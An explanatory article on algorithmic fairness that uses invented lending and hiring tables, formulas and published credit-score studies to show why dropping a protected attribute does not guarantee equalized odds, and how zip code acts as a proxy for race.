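# Why dropping protected attributes does not guarantee equalized odds, and how proxies such as zip code stand in for them

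## Equalized odds and what it means to drop a protected attribute

Equalized odds, a term introduced in 2016, is a test of whether a predictive model treats groups of people fairly. A model passes if people with the same true outcome, such as repaying a loan or doing a job well, have the same chance of a favourable prediction whatever their race, sex or other group. Leaving race or sex out of the model's data is an older safeguard, but it does not guarantee equal error rates. Much of the reason follows from the definitions, which a small lending example can illustrate.

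### A lender and two groups

A lender decides which applicants get a loan using recorded facts about each one, such as income, debts and payment history. These facts are the features, $X$. The outcome, $Y$, is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. A model turns the features into a yes-or-no prediction, $\hat{Y}$, and the lender approves applicants with $\hat{Y}=1$. Often the model first computes a score, $R$, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender picks a cut-off. The protected attribute, $A$, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or a policy forbids discrimination. A group is everyone with the same value of $A$.

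Suppose this lender's model uses a single feature, whether an applicant has a clean payment record. In both groups, 90% of applicants with a clean record repay, and 40% of the rest do. The model therefore gives everyone a score of either 0.9 or 0.4, and the lender approves those who score 0.9. In group 0, 800 of 1,000 applicants have a clean record, compared with 400 of 1,000 in group 1. These invented numbers give the following counts.

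| | Group 0, approved | Group 0, declined | Group 1, approved | Group 1, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays ($Y=1$) | 720 | 80 | 360 | 240 |
| Defaults ($Y=0$) | 80 | 120 | 40 | 360 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 400 | 600 |

The share of a group with $Y=1$ is its base rate, here 80% in group 0 and 60% in group 1. (A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, treats that as a problem in its own right.)

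Two rates summarise how the model performs within a group. The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, which is 90% (720 of 800) in group 0 and 60% (360 of 600) in group 1. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves, which is 40% (80 of 200) in group 0 and 10% (40 of 400) in group 1. Applicants who would have repaid are therefore four times as likely to be rejected in group 1 as in group 0. "Positive" refers to the good outcome here, but in other uses, such as predicting who will default, it refers to the bad one, and the two kinds of error swap meaning. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, call this a frequent source of confusion.

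### Four criteria, one table

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, it requires both rates to match:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

Equivalently, $\hat{Y}$ is independent of $A$ given $Y$. Once you know whether a person repays, knowing their group doesn't help you predict the lender's decision. The lender in the table violates this condition both for people who repay (90% against 60%) and for people who don't (40% against 10%).

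Equal opportunity, from the same paper, is the weaker condition that keeps only the $y=1$ half:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1).$$

This condition requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, but it doesn't limit how the lender treats people who would default. The lender also fails this condition. It suits cases where wrongly refusing someone matters more than wrongly accepting someone.

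Demographic parity leaves the outcome out entirely. It requires the same share of approvals in every group, so that $\hat{Y}$ is independent of $A$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

The lender approves 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Demographic parity was already a common idea in 2016, when Hardt and his colleagues proposed equalized odds, largely because they were dissatisfied with it. One complaint, which goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), is that a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass if the approval rates match. The other is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 800 repayers in group 0 and the 600 in group 1, and would fail demographic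 parity. It would pass equalized odds, as $\hat{Y}=Y$ always does, because the true positive rate would be 100% and the false positive rate zero in both groups.

How far apart the two criteria are depends on the base rates, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) takes up when both can hold. The basic relation needs one line of algebra. If a model satisfies equalized odds, with true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ in both groups, then a group with base rate $p$ has an approval rate of $tp + f(1-p)$. The difference between the groups' approval rates is

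$$(t-f)(p_0-p_1).$$

The gap in approval rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or if $t=f$, meaning that the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. With base rates of 80% and 60%, a model with $t=80\%$ and $f=20\%$ in both groups would have an approval rate 12 percentage points higher for group 0 than for the other group.

The last criterion concerns the score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use the name calibration within groups for the requirement that a score mean what it appears to mean in each group separately:

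$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and every group } a.$$

Among people with a score of 0.9, 90% should repay in each group. The lender's model meets this criterion exactly. Of the approved applicants, 720 of 800 in group 0 and 360 of 400 in group 1 repay, which is 90% in each group. Of the declined applicants, 80 of 200 in group 0 and 240 of 600 in group 1 would have repaid, which is 40% in each group. Yet the same model misses the other three criteria by a wide margin, so calling a model "fair" or "unbiased" on statistical grounds is ambiguous without naming the criterion.

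Hardt and colleagues offer equalized odds as a way to find and measure possible problems, and they warn that neither passing nor failing the test proves whether a model is fair. They also point out that the measure depends on the quality of $Y$. If the records of who defaulted are unreliable or biased against one group, equal error rates measured against those records will reflect those flaws.

### What dropping the attribute means

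A blind model does not take the protected attribute $A$ as an input. It has the form $\hat{Y}=f(X)$, whereas an ordinary model can also use $A$ and have the form $\hat{Y}=f(X,A)$. Relying on blindness to secure fairness is called fairness through unawareness.

Definitions differ on whether the protected attribute may be used in training, when a computer fits the model to past records. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) excludes it only from the prediction process. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MS&E 125 course, is stricter and excludes it from both training and decisions. "Dropping the column" refers to this stricter version. In a loan model, for example, the builders delete race from the table of past loans before fitting the model, and new applicants' files don't contain it either.

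Using the attribute only in training has different effects from dropping it altogether. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call methods of this kind disparate learning processes. The training procedure uses each person's group to push the model towards some form of parity, for example by adding a penalty when the groups' approval rates diverge. The finished model then runs on $X$ alone, so it is blind by the looser definition. In a simulated hiring example, where women had on average fewer years of work experience than men, such a procedure brought the two hiring rates close together by giving weight to hair length. That helped some long-haired men and led to the rejection of some short-haired women who would otherwise have been hired.

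Dropping $A$ before training places no constraint on error rates across groups. An ordinary training procedure selects the combination of features that best predicts $Y$, and without $A$ in the data it cannot compute each group's error rates, let alone equalize them. If the fitted model's error rates turn out equal, that is because of the population and the features, not because the procedure was designed to equalize them.

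### Why people drop it

The most obvious reason to drop a protected attribute is that ignoring it looks like equal treatment. The Stanford MS&E 125 chapter describes as a "folk theory" the idea that a model with no race column cannot discriminate on race. Leaving out the attribute is also the easiest fairness criterion to check, since an inspector only has to read the list of inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) places this approach in the tradition of procedural fairness, which judges a decision by the process behind it rather than by its results.

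Dropping protected attributes has some merit. A deterministic blind model guarantees that two applicants with identical features get identical decisions, whatever their groups, which many human loan officers could not guarantee. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, gives the example of removing gender and ethnicity from résumés before anyone reads them, and says that unawareness reduces explicit bias but is generally not enough. Gajane and Pechenizkiy are critical of the idea on the whole, but cite studies in which a blind approach worked for particular tasks.

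Many organisations also have little choice about dropping protected attributes. US credit law, for example, keeps them out of credit-scoring models. Sometimes organisations are not even allowed to collect the information, which is the situation that *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) addresses. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) notes that credit card companies have no right to ask applicants their race but must still show that their decisions do not discriminate. It gives the example of the Apple Card. Married couples reported large differences between the two spouses' credit limits despite shared finances and similar incomes, and a company without records of its customers' sex would have had to guess it to check for discrimination. A lender that has never recorded $A$ cannot draw up the table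 above.

Warnings about fairness through unawareness predate equalized odds. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that software extracts from past decisions on credit and benefits. They found that removing all the discriminatory attributes was "not enough when other background knowledge is available". For instance, someone who knows the racial makeup of neighbourhoods can connect a rule about neighbourhoods to race, as in redlining. Dwork and her co-authors later listed "redundant encodings" of group membership among the practices that a definition of fairness should prevent, in a paper titled *Fairness Through Awareness*. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues took only two sentences to dismiss fairness through unawareness as ineffective, citing the 2008 paper for the reason.

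### The gap between the two conditions

Redundant encodings are only one reason that blindness does not guarantee equalized odds. Blindness is a condition on a model's inputs, while equalized odds is a condition on the joint distribution of $\hat{Y}$, $A$ and $Y$, which describes how often each combination of prediction, group and outcome occurs in a population. Neither condition implies the other. Hardt and colleagues call criteria like equalized odds "oblivious" because an auditor can check them without knowing which features the model uses or how it combines them.

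The lender's blind model fails equalized odds, but the lender could satisfy it by using the attribute openly. It could approve a random 10 in 13 of the clean records in group 0, and in group 1 every clean record plus a random 3 in 13 of the other applicants. The true positive rate would then be 9/13, about 69%, in both groups, and the false positive rate 4/13, about 31%. To apply this rule, the lender would need to know each applicant's group when deciding, which, as Jagielski and colleagues note, can itself count as a form of unequal treatment. A blind model can also satisfy equalized odds. A lender that approved everybody would soon go out of business, but it would be blind and have equal error rates in both groups.

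Writing out the error rates of a blind model shows where the trouble comes in. If $f(x)$ is 1 for features that lead to approval and 0 for the rest, then

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = \sum_x f(x)\, P(X=x \mid Y=y, A=a).$$

Dropping the attribute ensures that $f$ is the same for both groups, but it has no effect on the other factor, which is how common each set of features is among, say, the repayers of group $a$. In the example, 90% of the repayers in group 0 and 60% of the repayers in group 1 have a clean record, and those are the two true positive rates. Treating people with the same features equally guarantees equal treatment of people with the same outcome only if those people have much the same features in every group. In a town where 80% of applicants in both groups have clean records, with repayment as before, the same model would satisfy equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues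 give their scoring rules no access to a person's group, and they note that such a rule can still be biased between groups.

Bayes' rule breaks the troublesome factor into parts:

$$P(X=x \mid Y=y, A=a) = \frac{P(Y=y \mid X=x, A=a)\; P(X=x \mid A=a)}{P(Y=y \mid A=a)}.$$

The features may predict the outcome differently in different groups, so that $P(Y=y \mid X=x, A=a)$ changes with $a$. Mozannar and colleagues observe that this can make error rates differ between groups even when the features are independent of the attribute. Features may also act as proxies, carrying enough information about the attribute to stand in for it, as zip code does for race in a segregated city. Finally, a feature may be a legitimate predictor that is more common in one group than in another, like the clean payment record in the lender's files.

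## Why features unrelated to group membership can still produce unequal error rates

A lender worried about proxies might delete race from its files and then keep only the features that, alone and in combination, are equally common in every group, so that the files give no clue to an applicant's race. These features $X$ are independent of the attribute $A$, written $X \perp A$. As Mozannar and colleagues observed in passing, this independence is not enough to equalize error rates.

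The lender's effort does achieve something. If the features have the same distribution in every group, so does anything a model computes from them, including the decision:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \sum_x f(x)\,P(X=x \mid A=a) = \sum_x f(x)\,P(X=x).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the group $a$. Every blind model with these features therefore approves the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Researchers also call demographic parity "independence" and equalized odds "separation", as in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026). The lender screened its features without information about who repays, so it could not ensure separation.

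### Learning the outcome can reveal the group

A blind model is guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds only if people with the same outcome have the same mix of features in every group, or $X \perp A \mid Y$. By Bayes' rule, that mix depends on how common the features are in the group as a whole, the chance of repayment given the features, and the group's base rate of repayment. The lender's screening has equalized only the first, so the other two can still differ between groups. For example, if people with clean payment records have a 90% chance of repaying in one group and a 60% chance in the other, the share of repayers with clean records will generally differ between the groups.

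An extreme case appears in *Homework 2* (2023), a set of problems and solutions from Han Zhao's course on trustworthy machine learning. Let the feature $X$ and the group $A$ be independent fair coin flips, and let the label be $Y = X \text{ xor } A$, so $Y$ is 1 when $X$ and $A$ differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a model predicts $\hat{Y}=X$. In group 0, $Y$ always equals $X$, so the model is always right, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. In group 1 it is always wrong, so the two rates are reversed. Yet half of each group has $X=1$ and half has $Y=1$, so neither value alone helps predict a person's group. The two together determine it, because $X$ and $Y$ match only in group 0.

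The same thing happens whenever two unrelated factors both affect a third. Suppose a car fails to start only if its battery is dead or its tank is empty, and the two problems are unrelated. Among cars that won't start, one with a full tank must have a dead battery. The feature and the group correspond to the battery and the tank, and the outcome corresponds to the car's failure to start.

Predictions that are independent of $A$ overall can still depend on $A$ among people with the same outcome. The answer to the next problem in the homework solutions overlooks this and uses the independence of a classifier's predictions from $A$ to conclude that the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

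### Two tests that half of each group passes

Less extreme numbers have the same effect. Suppose an employer hires everyone who passes a short aptitude test. $X=1$ means that a person passes, $Y=1$ means that they would do the job well, and $\hat{Y}=X$. Half of each group passes. The designers tried out the questions only on members of group 0, and the test works better there. In group 0, 90% of those who pass would do well, as would 10% of those who fail. In group 1, the figures are 60% and 40%. (These numbers are invented.) For 1,000 people in each group, the counts are as follows.

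| | Group 0, pass | Group 0, fail | Group 1, pass | Group 1, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would do well ($Y=1$) | 450 | 50 | 300 | 200 |
| Would not ($Y=0$) | 50 | 450 | 200 | 300 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Both groups have a base rate of 50%, and the employer hires 50% of each. But the true positive rate is 90% (450 of 500) in group 0 and 60% (300 of 500) in group 1, while the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. A capable person in group 1 is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group 0. The employer's data contain no proxies for group membership, because the only feature carries no information about it.

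No blind rule can equalize the error rates while still using the test. Suppose the employer hires a share $q_1$ of those who pass and a share $q_0$ of those who fail, choosing at random within each set. The true positive rate is $0.9q_1 + 0.1q_0$ in group 0 and $0.6q_1 + 0.4q_0$ in group 1. The difference is $0.3(q_1 - q_0)$, which is zero only if passing has no effect on a person's chance of being hired. An employer that knew each applicant's group could equalize the rates by hiring a random 5 in 8 of group 0's passers and 3 in 8 of its failers, which would give group 0 the same 60% true positive rate and 40% false positive rate as group 1. But this wouldn't help any capable applicants in group 1, so a test that worked as well for group 1 as for group 0 would be far better.

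A model can meet one of the two requirements of equalized odds and fail the other. Suppose a model selects everyone who passes a different test, and half of each group again passes. In group 0, 90% of those who pass and 30% of those who fail would do well. In group 1, the figures are 60% and 20%. The true positive rate is then 75% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 12.5% in group 0 and about 33% in group 1.

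| | Group 0, pass | Group 0, fail | Group 1, pass | Group 1, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would do well ($Y=1$) | 450 | 150 | 300 | 100 |
| Would not ($Y=0$) | 50 | 350 | 200 | 400 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The base rates are now 60% and 40%. The true positive rate is 75% in both groups (450 of 600 and 300 of 400), so the employer satisfies equal opportunity. It does not satisfy equalized odds, because the false positive rates are 12.5% (50 of 400) and 33.3% (200 of 600).

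The true positive rates match because in both groups people who pass are three times as likely to do well as people who fail. The false positive rates differ because in group 0 people who pass are one-seventh as likely to do badly as people who fail (10% against 70%), while in group 1 they are half as likely (40% against 80%).

### Why equal selection rates and equal error rates rarely coexist

Changing the second test's numbers would not have helped as long as the base rates stayed at 60% and 40% and the test kept some predictive value. For a yes-or-no outcome, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or the prediction is uninformative. *Homework 2* presents this as an "incompatibility theorem". It follows from the earlier formula for the gap in approval rates under equalized odds, $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(p_0-p_1)$, where TPR and FPR are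 the true and false positive rates that the groups share, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their base rates. Demographic parity requires that gap to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR, in which case the prediction is no better than chance.

When a lender's or employer's features are independent of group, all of its blind models satisfy demographic parity. So if base rates differ between groups, every such model with any predictive value violates equalized odds. Equal base rates remove this obstacle but don't guarantee equalized odds, as the first aptitude test shows.

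McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, measures the fraction of the difference in base rates that shows up in the decisions as $\alpha = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$. If the base rates differ and the predictions are useful but imperfect, $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so equalized odds requires a gap in selection rates that is smaller than the base-rate gap but not zero.

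One might reply that nobody needs error rates to match exactly. McNamara covers this too. Let each group's true and false positive rates lie within a fraction $\delta$ of the rates for everyone together. The selection gap can then stray from $\alpha(p_0-p_1)$ by at most $\delta\beta$, where

$$\beta = (p_0+p_1)\,\text{TPR} + (2-p_0-p_1)\,\text{FPR}.$$

A selection gap of zero therefore requires $\delta$ to be at least $\alpha(p_0-p_1)/\beta$. For the second aptitude test, the overall true and false positive rates are 75% and 25%, so $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 1 and $\delta$ must be at least 0.1. With these overall rates and base rates, any model that hires from both groups at the same rate must have a group whose true or false positive rate differs from the overall rate by at least a tenth of that overall rate. The actual test deviates by much more than this minimum, since group 0's false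 positive rate is half the overall rate.

The theorem depends on there being only two outcomes. Suppose a lender distinguishes defaulting, paying late and paying on time. In group 0, a quarter of applicants would default, half would pay late and a quarter would pay on time. In group 1, a third would do each. If the lender approves 20% of defaulters, 50% of late payers and 80% of punctual payers in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds. It also approves exactly half of each group, because the differences in outcomes happen to cancel. With only two outcomes, a difference in base rates cannot cancel out this way.

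### What independent features would have to satisfy

It is now possible to say exactly when independent features are safe. Suppose that $X \perp A$, that $X$ carries some information about a yes-or-no outcome, and that every predictor built on $X$ satisfies equalized odds. At least one of those predictors is informative, and it satisfies demographic parity as well, so by the theorem the base rates must be equal, or $Y \perp A$. Next, for each feature value $x$, consider the predictor that approves exactly the people with $X=x$. Because it too satisfies equalized odds, $P(X=x \mid Y=y, A=a)$ is the same in every group. Putting the two facts together gives

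$$P(X=x, Y=y \mid A=a) = P(X=x \mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y) = P(X=x, Y=y).$$

If the features and the outcome are jointly independent of group, meaning that their combination has the same distribution in every group, then any error rate calculated from them is also the same in every group.

Dividing both sides by $P(X=x)$ puts the condition in a more practical form:

$$P(Y=y \mid X=x, A=a) = P(Y=y \mid X=x).$$

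Each feature value must correspond to the same chance of success in every group. Both aptitude tests fail this requirement, since people who pass have a 90% chance of success in one group and a 60% chance in the other. To detect this difference, an employer needs to know how people in each group performed, because comparing pass rates isn't enough.

The word "every" in the condition matters because a single predictor can satisfy equalized odds by luck. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) gives the requirement for one deterministic predictor. Among people with a given outcome, the total share whose feature values lead to approval must be the same in every group, though the share with each value can differ. For example, a lender might sort applicants into top, middle and bottom bands, with a third of each group in each band. Let the repayment rates be 90%, 70% and 20% in group 0, and 70%,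 90% and 20% in group 1. If the lender approves the top two bands, its error rates are equal across groups because the differences in those bands offset each other. If it moves the cut-off to approve only the top band, the true positive rates become 50% in group 0 and 39% in group 1.

### Features that differ between groups and do no harm

A feature can correlate with group membership and still satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues describe a feature that is related to group only through the outcome, and suggest that an insurance applicant's driving record might be an example. Such a feature is independent of $A$ given $Y$, so any prediction a model computes from it alone has the same error rates in every group.

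For example, suppose 80% of a lender's applicants in group 0 and 60% in group 1 would repay. In both groups, 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have a clean payment record. Among 1,000 applicants from each group, 760 in group 0 have a clean record (720 repayers and 40 defaulters), compared with 620 in group 1 (540 repayers and 80 defaulters). A clean record is therefore correlated with group, but if the lender approves everyone who has one, the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups.

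A compliance officer who screened features by their correlation with race would drop this payment record and keep the aptitude test, but the opposite choice would be right if the aim is equal error rates.

The payment record is harmless only if the lender uses it alone. Hardt and colleagues add a second feature, such as the languages spoken at home, that is closely tied to group membership but adds no information about repayment once group membership is known. Because the base rates differ between groups, this feature improves the predictions. The most accurate score combines the two features, in effect adding or subtracting points according to group, and it violates equalized odds. Ordinary training on both features would tend toward that score.

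### How unequally real features predict

Real features are never completely independent of race or sex, but some people try to make them so, for example by training a model to produce a version of the data that carries no information about group. The closer they come, the more directly the theorem applies. Error rates can also differ when independence is only approximate. If 52% of group 0 and 48% of group 1 passed the first aptitude test, the true positive rates would be 91% and 58% instead of 90% and 60%.

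Error rates can differ between groups when features predict better in some groups than in others. Credit scores are a useful example because lenders report late payments to credit bureaus and US law keeps race out of the scores. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 scores from 2003 to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each racial group. The curve shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. A score that satisfied equalized odds at every cut-off would have identical curves for all groups. The scores distinguished defaulters from non-defaulters more accurately among white borrowers than among minority borrowers.

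A common summary of such a curve is the area under it, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen non-defaulter has a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two groups have different AUCs, their curves differ, so the score must violate equalized odds at some cut-offs, though not necessarily at the one a lender uses.

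Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this for US mortgage applicants, using a panel of credit records for 50 million people. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, predicted later default. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so for everyone they counted whether the person fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next 24 months. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for people in the bottom quarter of incomes than for the rest. (They had to infer who belonged to a minority from names and addresses, and checked the results against mortgage records in which borrowers report their race.)

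Leaving group membership out of the credit score did not create the gap in accuracy between minority and other applicants, and adding it would not have removed the gap. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from as many as 219 items in the credit reports of 364,979 applicants. They then fitted a separate model for each group, which uses group membership about as fully as possible, but the gap barely changed. It also barely changed when they gave minority applicants more weight in training. The separate models relied on similar items in similar ways, so a given credit history, unlike a given aptitude test score, seems to have meant much the same in both groups.

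Minority and low-income applicants more often had credit files that are hard to predict from, which accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap in AUC. The AUC was 0.72 for thin files, those with only one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for files with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have thin files. Files with a serious past default were also less informative than clean ones (0.72 against 0.82), and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have them. Because these features are unevenly distributed between groups, this part of the gap is not a pure case of the aptitude-test problem.

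The rest of the gap is closer to this section's subject, because it remains among people with similar files. Most of it was among applicants with no past default, for whom the score has to predict a first one. Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans, which ordinary credit bureaus often miss, but this did not narrow the gap. They suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults harder to predict from any credit file. They call the evidence for this suggestive, and this explanation is probably the least settled part of their paper.

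Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better modelling. They trained a machine learning model on 79 features from Experian credit reports, all legally permitted in a credit score. Its average AUC was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used commercial score, and the improvement was largest for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The model gave less weight than the commercial score to the length of a person's credit history, and it handled thin files and past defaults better. These results are largely compatible with Blattner and Nelson's, although Albanesi and Vamossy present them as contradictory. Blattner and Nelson found that tailoring models to each group didn't help, but their models were only about as accurate as the commercial score. A much more accurate blind model can narrow the gap by helping the worst-served groups most, though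 it may not close it.

The same credit score can also go with different outcomes in different groups. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, which gave them each person's self-reported race. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a VantageScore 4.0 of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people and 39% of Asian people. A lender whose main feature is the score therefore faces the aptitude-test problem, in which the same value of $X$ predicts $Y$ differently in different groups. The pattern was broadly similar when the researchers replaced the commercial score with their own predictions, so they attribute it to the information in credit reports rather than to one company's formula.

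Their results also complicate the thin-file explanation. At age 30, Black people were slightly more likely than the overall population to have a credit file, and had 10 accounts on average compared with 11 for White people. Bakker and colleagues also note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper found no difference in default between groups with the same score. Mortgage applicants have better credit than the general population, which may explain some of the disagreement.

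Two groups can have equal error rates even when their default rates differ at the same score. In the harmless payment-record example, 95% of people with clean records repay in group 0 and 87% in group 1, but the error rates match. Testing for equalized odds requires comparing people with the same outcome. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, a 2026 article about the research, reports such a comparison for 25-year-olds who had never missed a payment and did not go on to miss one. On average, the Black consumers among them scored more than 30 points below the White consumers, and the Hispanic consumers scored 13 points below. The two ways of testing for bias give results in opposite directions, according to an abstract for an earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States*. Judged by later delinquencies, the scores are too generous to Black borrowers as a group,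 but Black borrowers who always pay on time get lower scores than White borrowers who do the same.

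## How zip code and other features stand in for the missing attribute

Most features in a lender's files carry some information about an applicant's group. If group membership would help predict repayment, a model trained without it will recover part of its predictive value from features correlated with it. Hardt and colleagues use the term "redundant encoding" for cases where other features can predict the protected attribute. Zip code is the standard American example because so many neighbourhoods are mostly of one race.

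### How a blind score averages over groups

A model trained to predict as accurately as possible from the features $X$ aims at $E[Y \mid X=x]$, the average outcome among people with features $x$. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the share of them with $Y=1$. The law of total expectation splits that average by group:

$$E[Y \mid X=x] = \sum_a E[Y \mid X=x, A=a]\; P(A=a \mid X=x).$$

The factor $E[Y \mid X=x, A=a]$ is the average outcome for people in group $a$ with features $x$, and the factor $P(A=a \mid X=x)$ is the probability that someone with those features belongs to group $a$. The model has no step that infers anyone's group. But the past records contain the groups in these proportions, so the best prediction made without the protected attribute is the same as if the model had estimated each person's probability of belonging to each group and weighted the groups' average outcomes by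 those probabilities.

Suppose a lender knows only which of two zip codes, north or south, each applicant lives in. Each of two groups has 1,000 applicants. In group 0, 90% repay, and in group 1, 70% do, wherever they live, so zip code has no effect of its own. But the town is segregated. Group 0 makes up 80% of the northern applicants, and group 1 makes up 80% of the southern ones. The best blind predictions are

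$$\text{north: } 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.86, \qquad \text{south: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.74.$$

With a cut-off of 0.80, the lender approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south.

| | Group 0, north (approved) | Group 0, south (declined) | Group 1, north (approved) | Group 1, south (declined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays ($Y=1$) | 720 | 180 | 140 | 560 |
| Defaults ($Y=0$) | 80 | 20 | 60 | 240 |
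| All | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |

The true positive rate is 80% in group 0 (720 of 900) and 20% in group 1 (140 of 700). The false positive rates are also 80% (80 of 100) and 20% (60 of 300). A person in group 0 who would default is therefore four times as likely to get a loan as a person in group 1 who would repay.

Within each group, repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval, so the model does no better than chance at separating them. Overall, it approves about 54% of repayers and 35% of defaulters, a gap that comes entirely from sorting people by group. A bank that looked only at the overall figures would think the model useful.

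If the lender had used race openly, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and the same cut-off, it would have approved all of group 0 and none of group 1. Deleting race narrows the gap from 100 percentage points to 60. How much it narrows depends on how often zip code indicates the wrong group.

Even a weak proxy can make error rates unequal. If the majority group made up only 55% of each zip code, the predictions would be 0.81 and 0.79. The cut-off would still fall between them, and the lender would approve 55% of group 0 and 45% of group 1. With a cut-off of 0.70, it would approve everybody and the error rates would be equal, no matter how segregated the town was.

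A feature can also reveal group perfectly and have no effect on the best prediction. If people with the same features repay at the same rate in every group, $E[Y \mid X=x, A=a]$ doesn't vary with $a$, and since the group probabilities add up to one, they drop out of the sum. So a proxy improves a prediction only where group membership carries information about the outcome that the other features miss. Suppose the groups in the example repay differently only because they have different savings. A lender that recorded savings would then gain nothing from zip code. (Its error rates might still differ, because savings themselves differ between the groups.)

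### The same effect in a regression

Economists know this effect as omitted-variable bias. Let the outcome follow

$$Y = \alpha + \beta X + \gamma A + \varepsilon.$$

Here $X$ is a single feature, and $A$ is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0. The constant $\alpha$ is a baseline. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change in $Y$ that goes with one more unit of $X$ among people of the same group, and $\gamma$ is the difference between the groups among people with the same $X$. Everything else that affects the outcome is in $\varepsilon$, which is uncorrelated with $X$ and $A$. Group and feature are related by

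$$A = \kappa + \delta X + u,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the share of group 1 as $X$ rises by one unit, $\kappa$ is a constant, and $u$ is the variation in group membership that $X$ doesn't account for. Putting this equation into the one above gives

$$Y = (\alpha + \gamma\kappa) + (\beta + \gamma\delta)X + (\varepsilon + \gamma u).$$

A regression without $A$ therefore gives $X$ a coefficient of $\beta + \gamma\delta$ instead of $\beta$. In the two-zip-code town, let $X$ be 1 in the north and 0 in the south. Then $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, and $\delta = 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. The coefficient is $0 + (-0.2)(-0.6) = 0.12$, which is the difference between the predictions of 0.86 for the north and 0.74 for the south.

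Now suppose that living in the north does help people repay a little, perhaps because jobs there are steadier, so that $\beta = 0.03$. The coefficient becomes 0.15. A lender with no record of race cannot tell that four-fifths of it comes from race. The two parts can also have opposite signs. If $\beta = -0.12$, the coefficient is zero and zip code looks irrelevant.

A lender that has records of $A$ can fit the model with and without it and compare the coefficients. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) traces this view of proxies back at least to a US Federal Trade Commission report. He warns that the comparison can mislead when two features are nearly identical, because some training methods split the weight between them arbitrarily.

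### What a zip code carries

The link between address and race in American cities results partly from policy. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, commissioned maps that graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and marked the lowest grade in red. Black neighbourhoods routinely received that grade. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, also treated the presence of Black residents as a risk. Congress outlawed racial discrimination in housing in 1968, but the residential patterns these policies helped create have persisted. The word "redlining" now has a broader meaning, and Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, use it for denying financial services to racial minorities indirectly, by exploiting the correlations between race, address and income.

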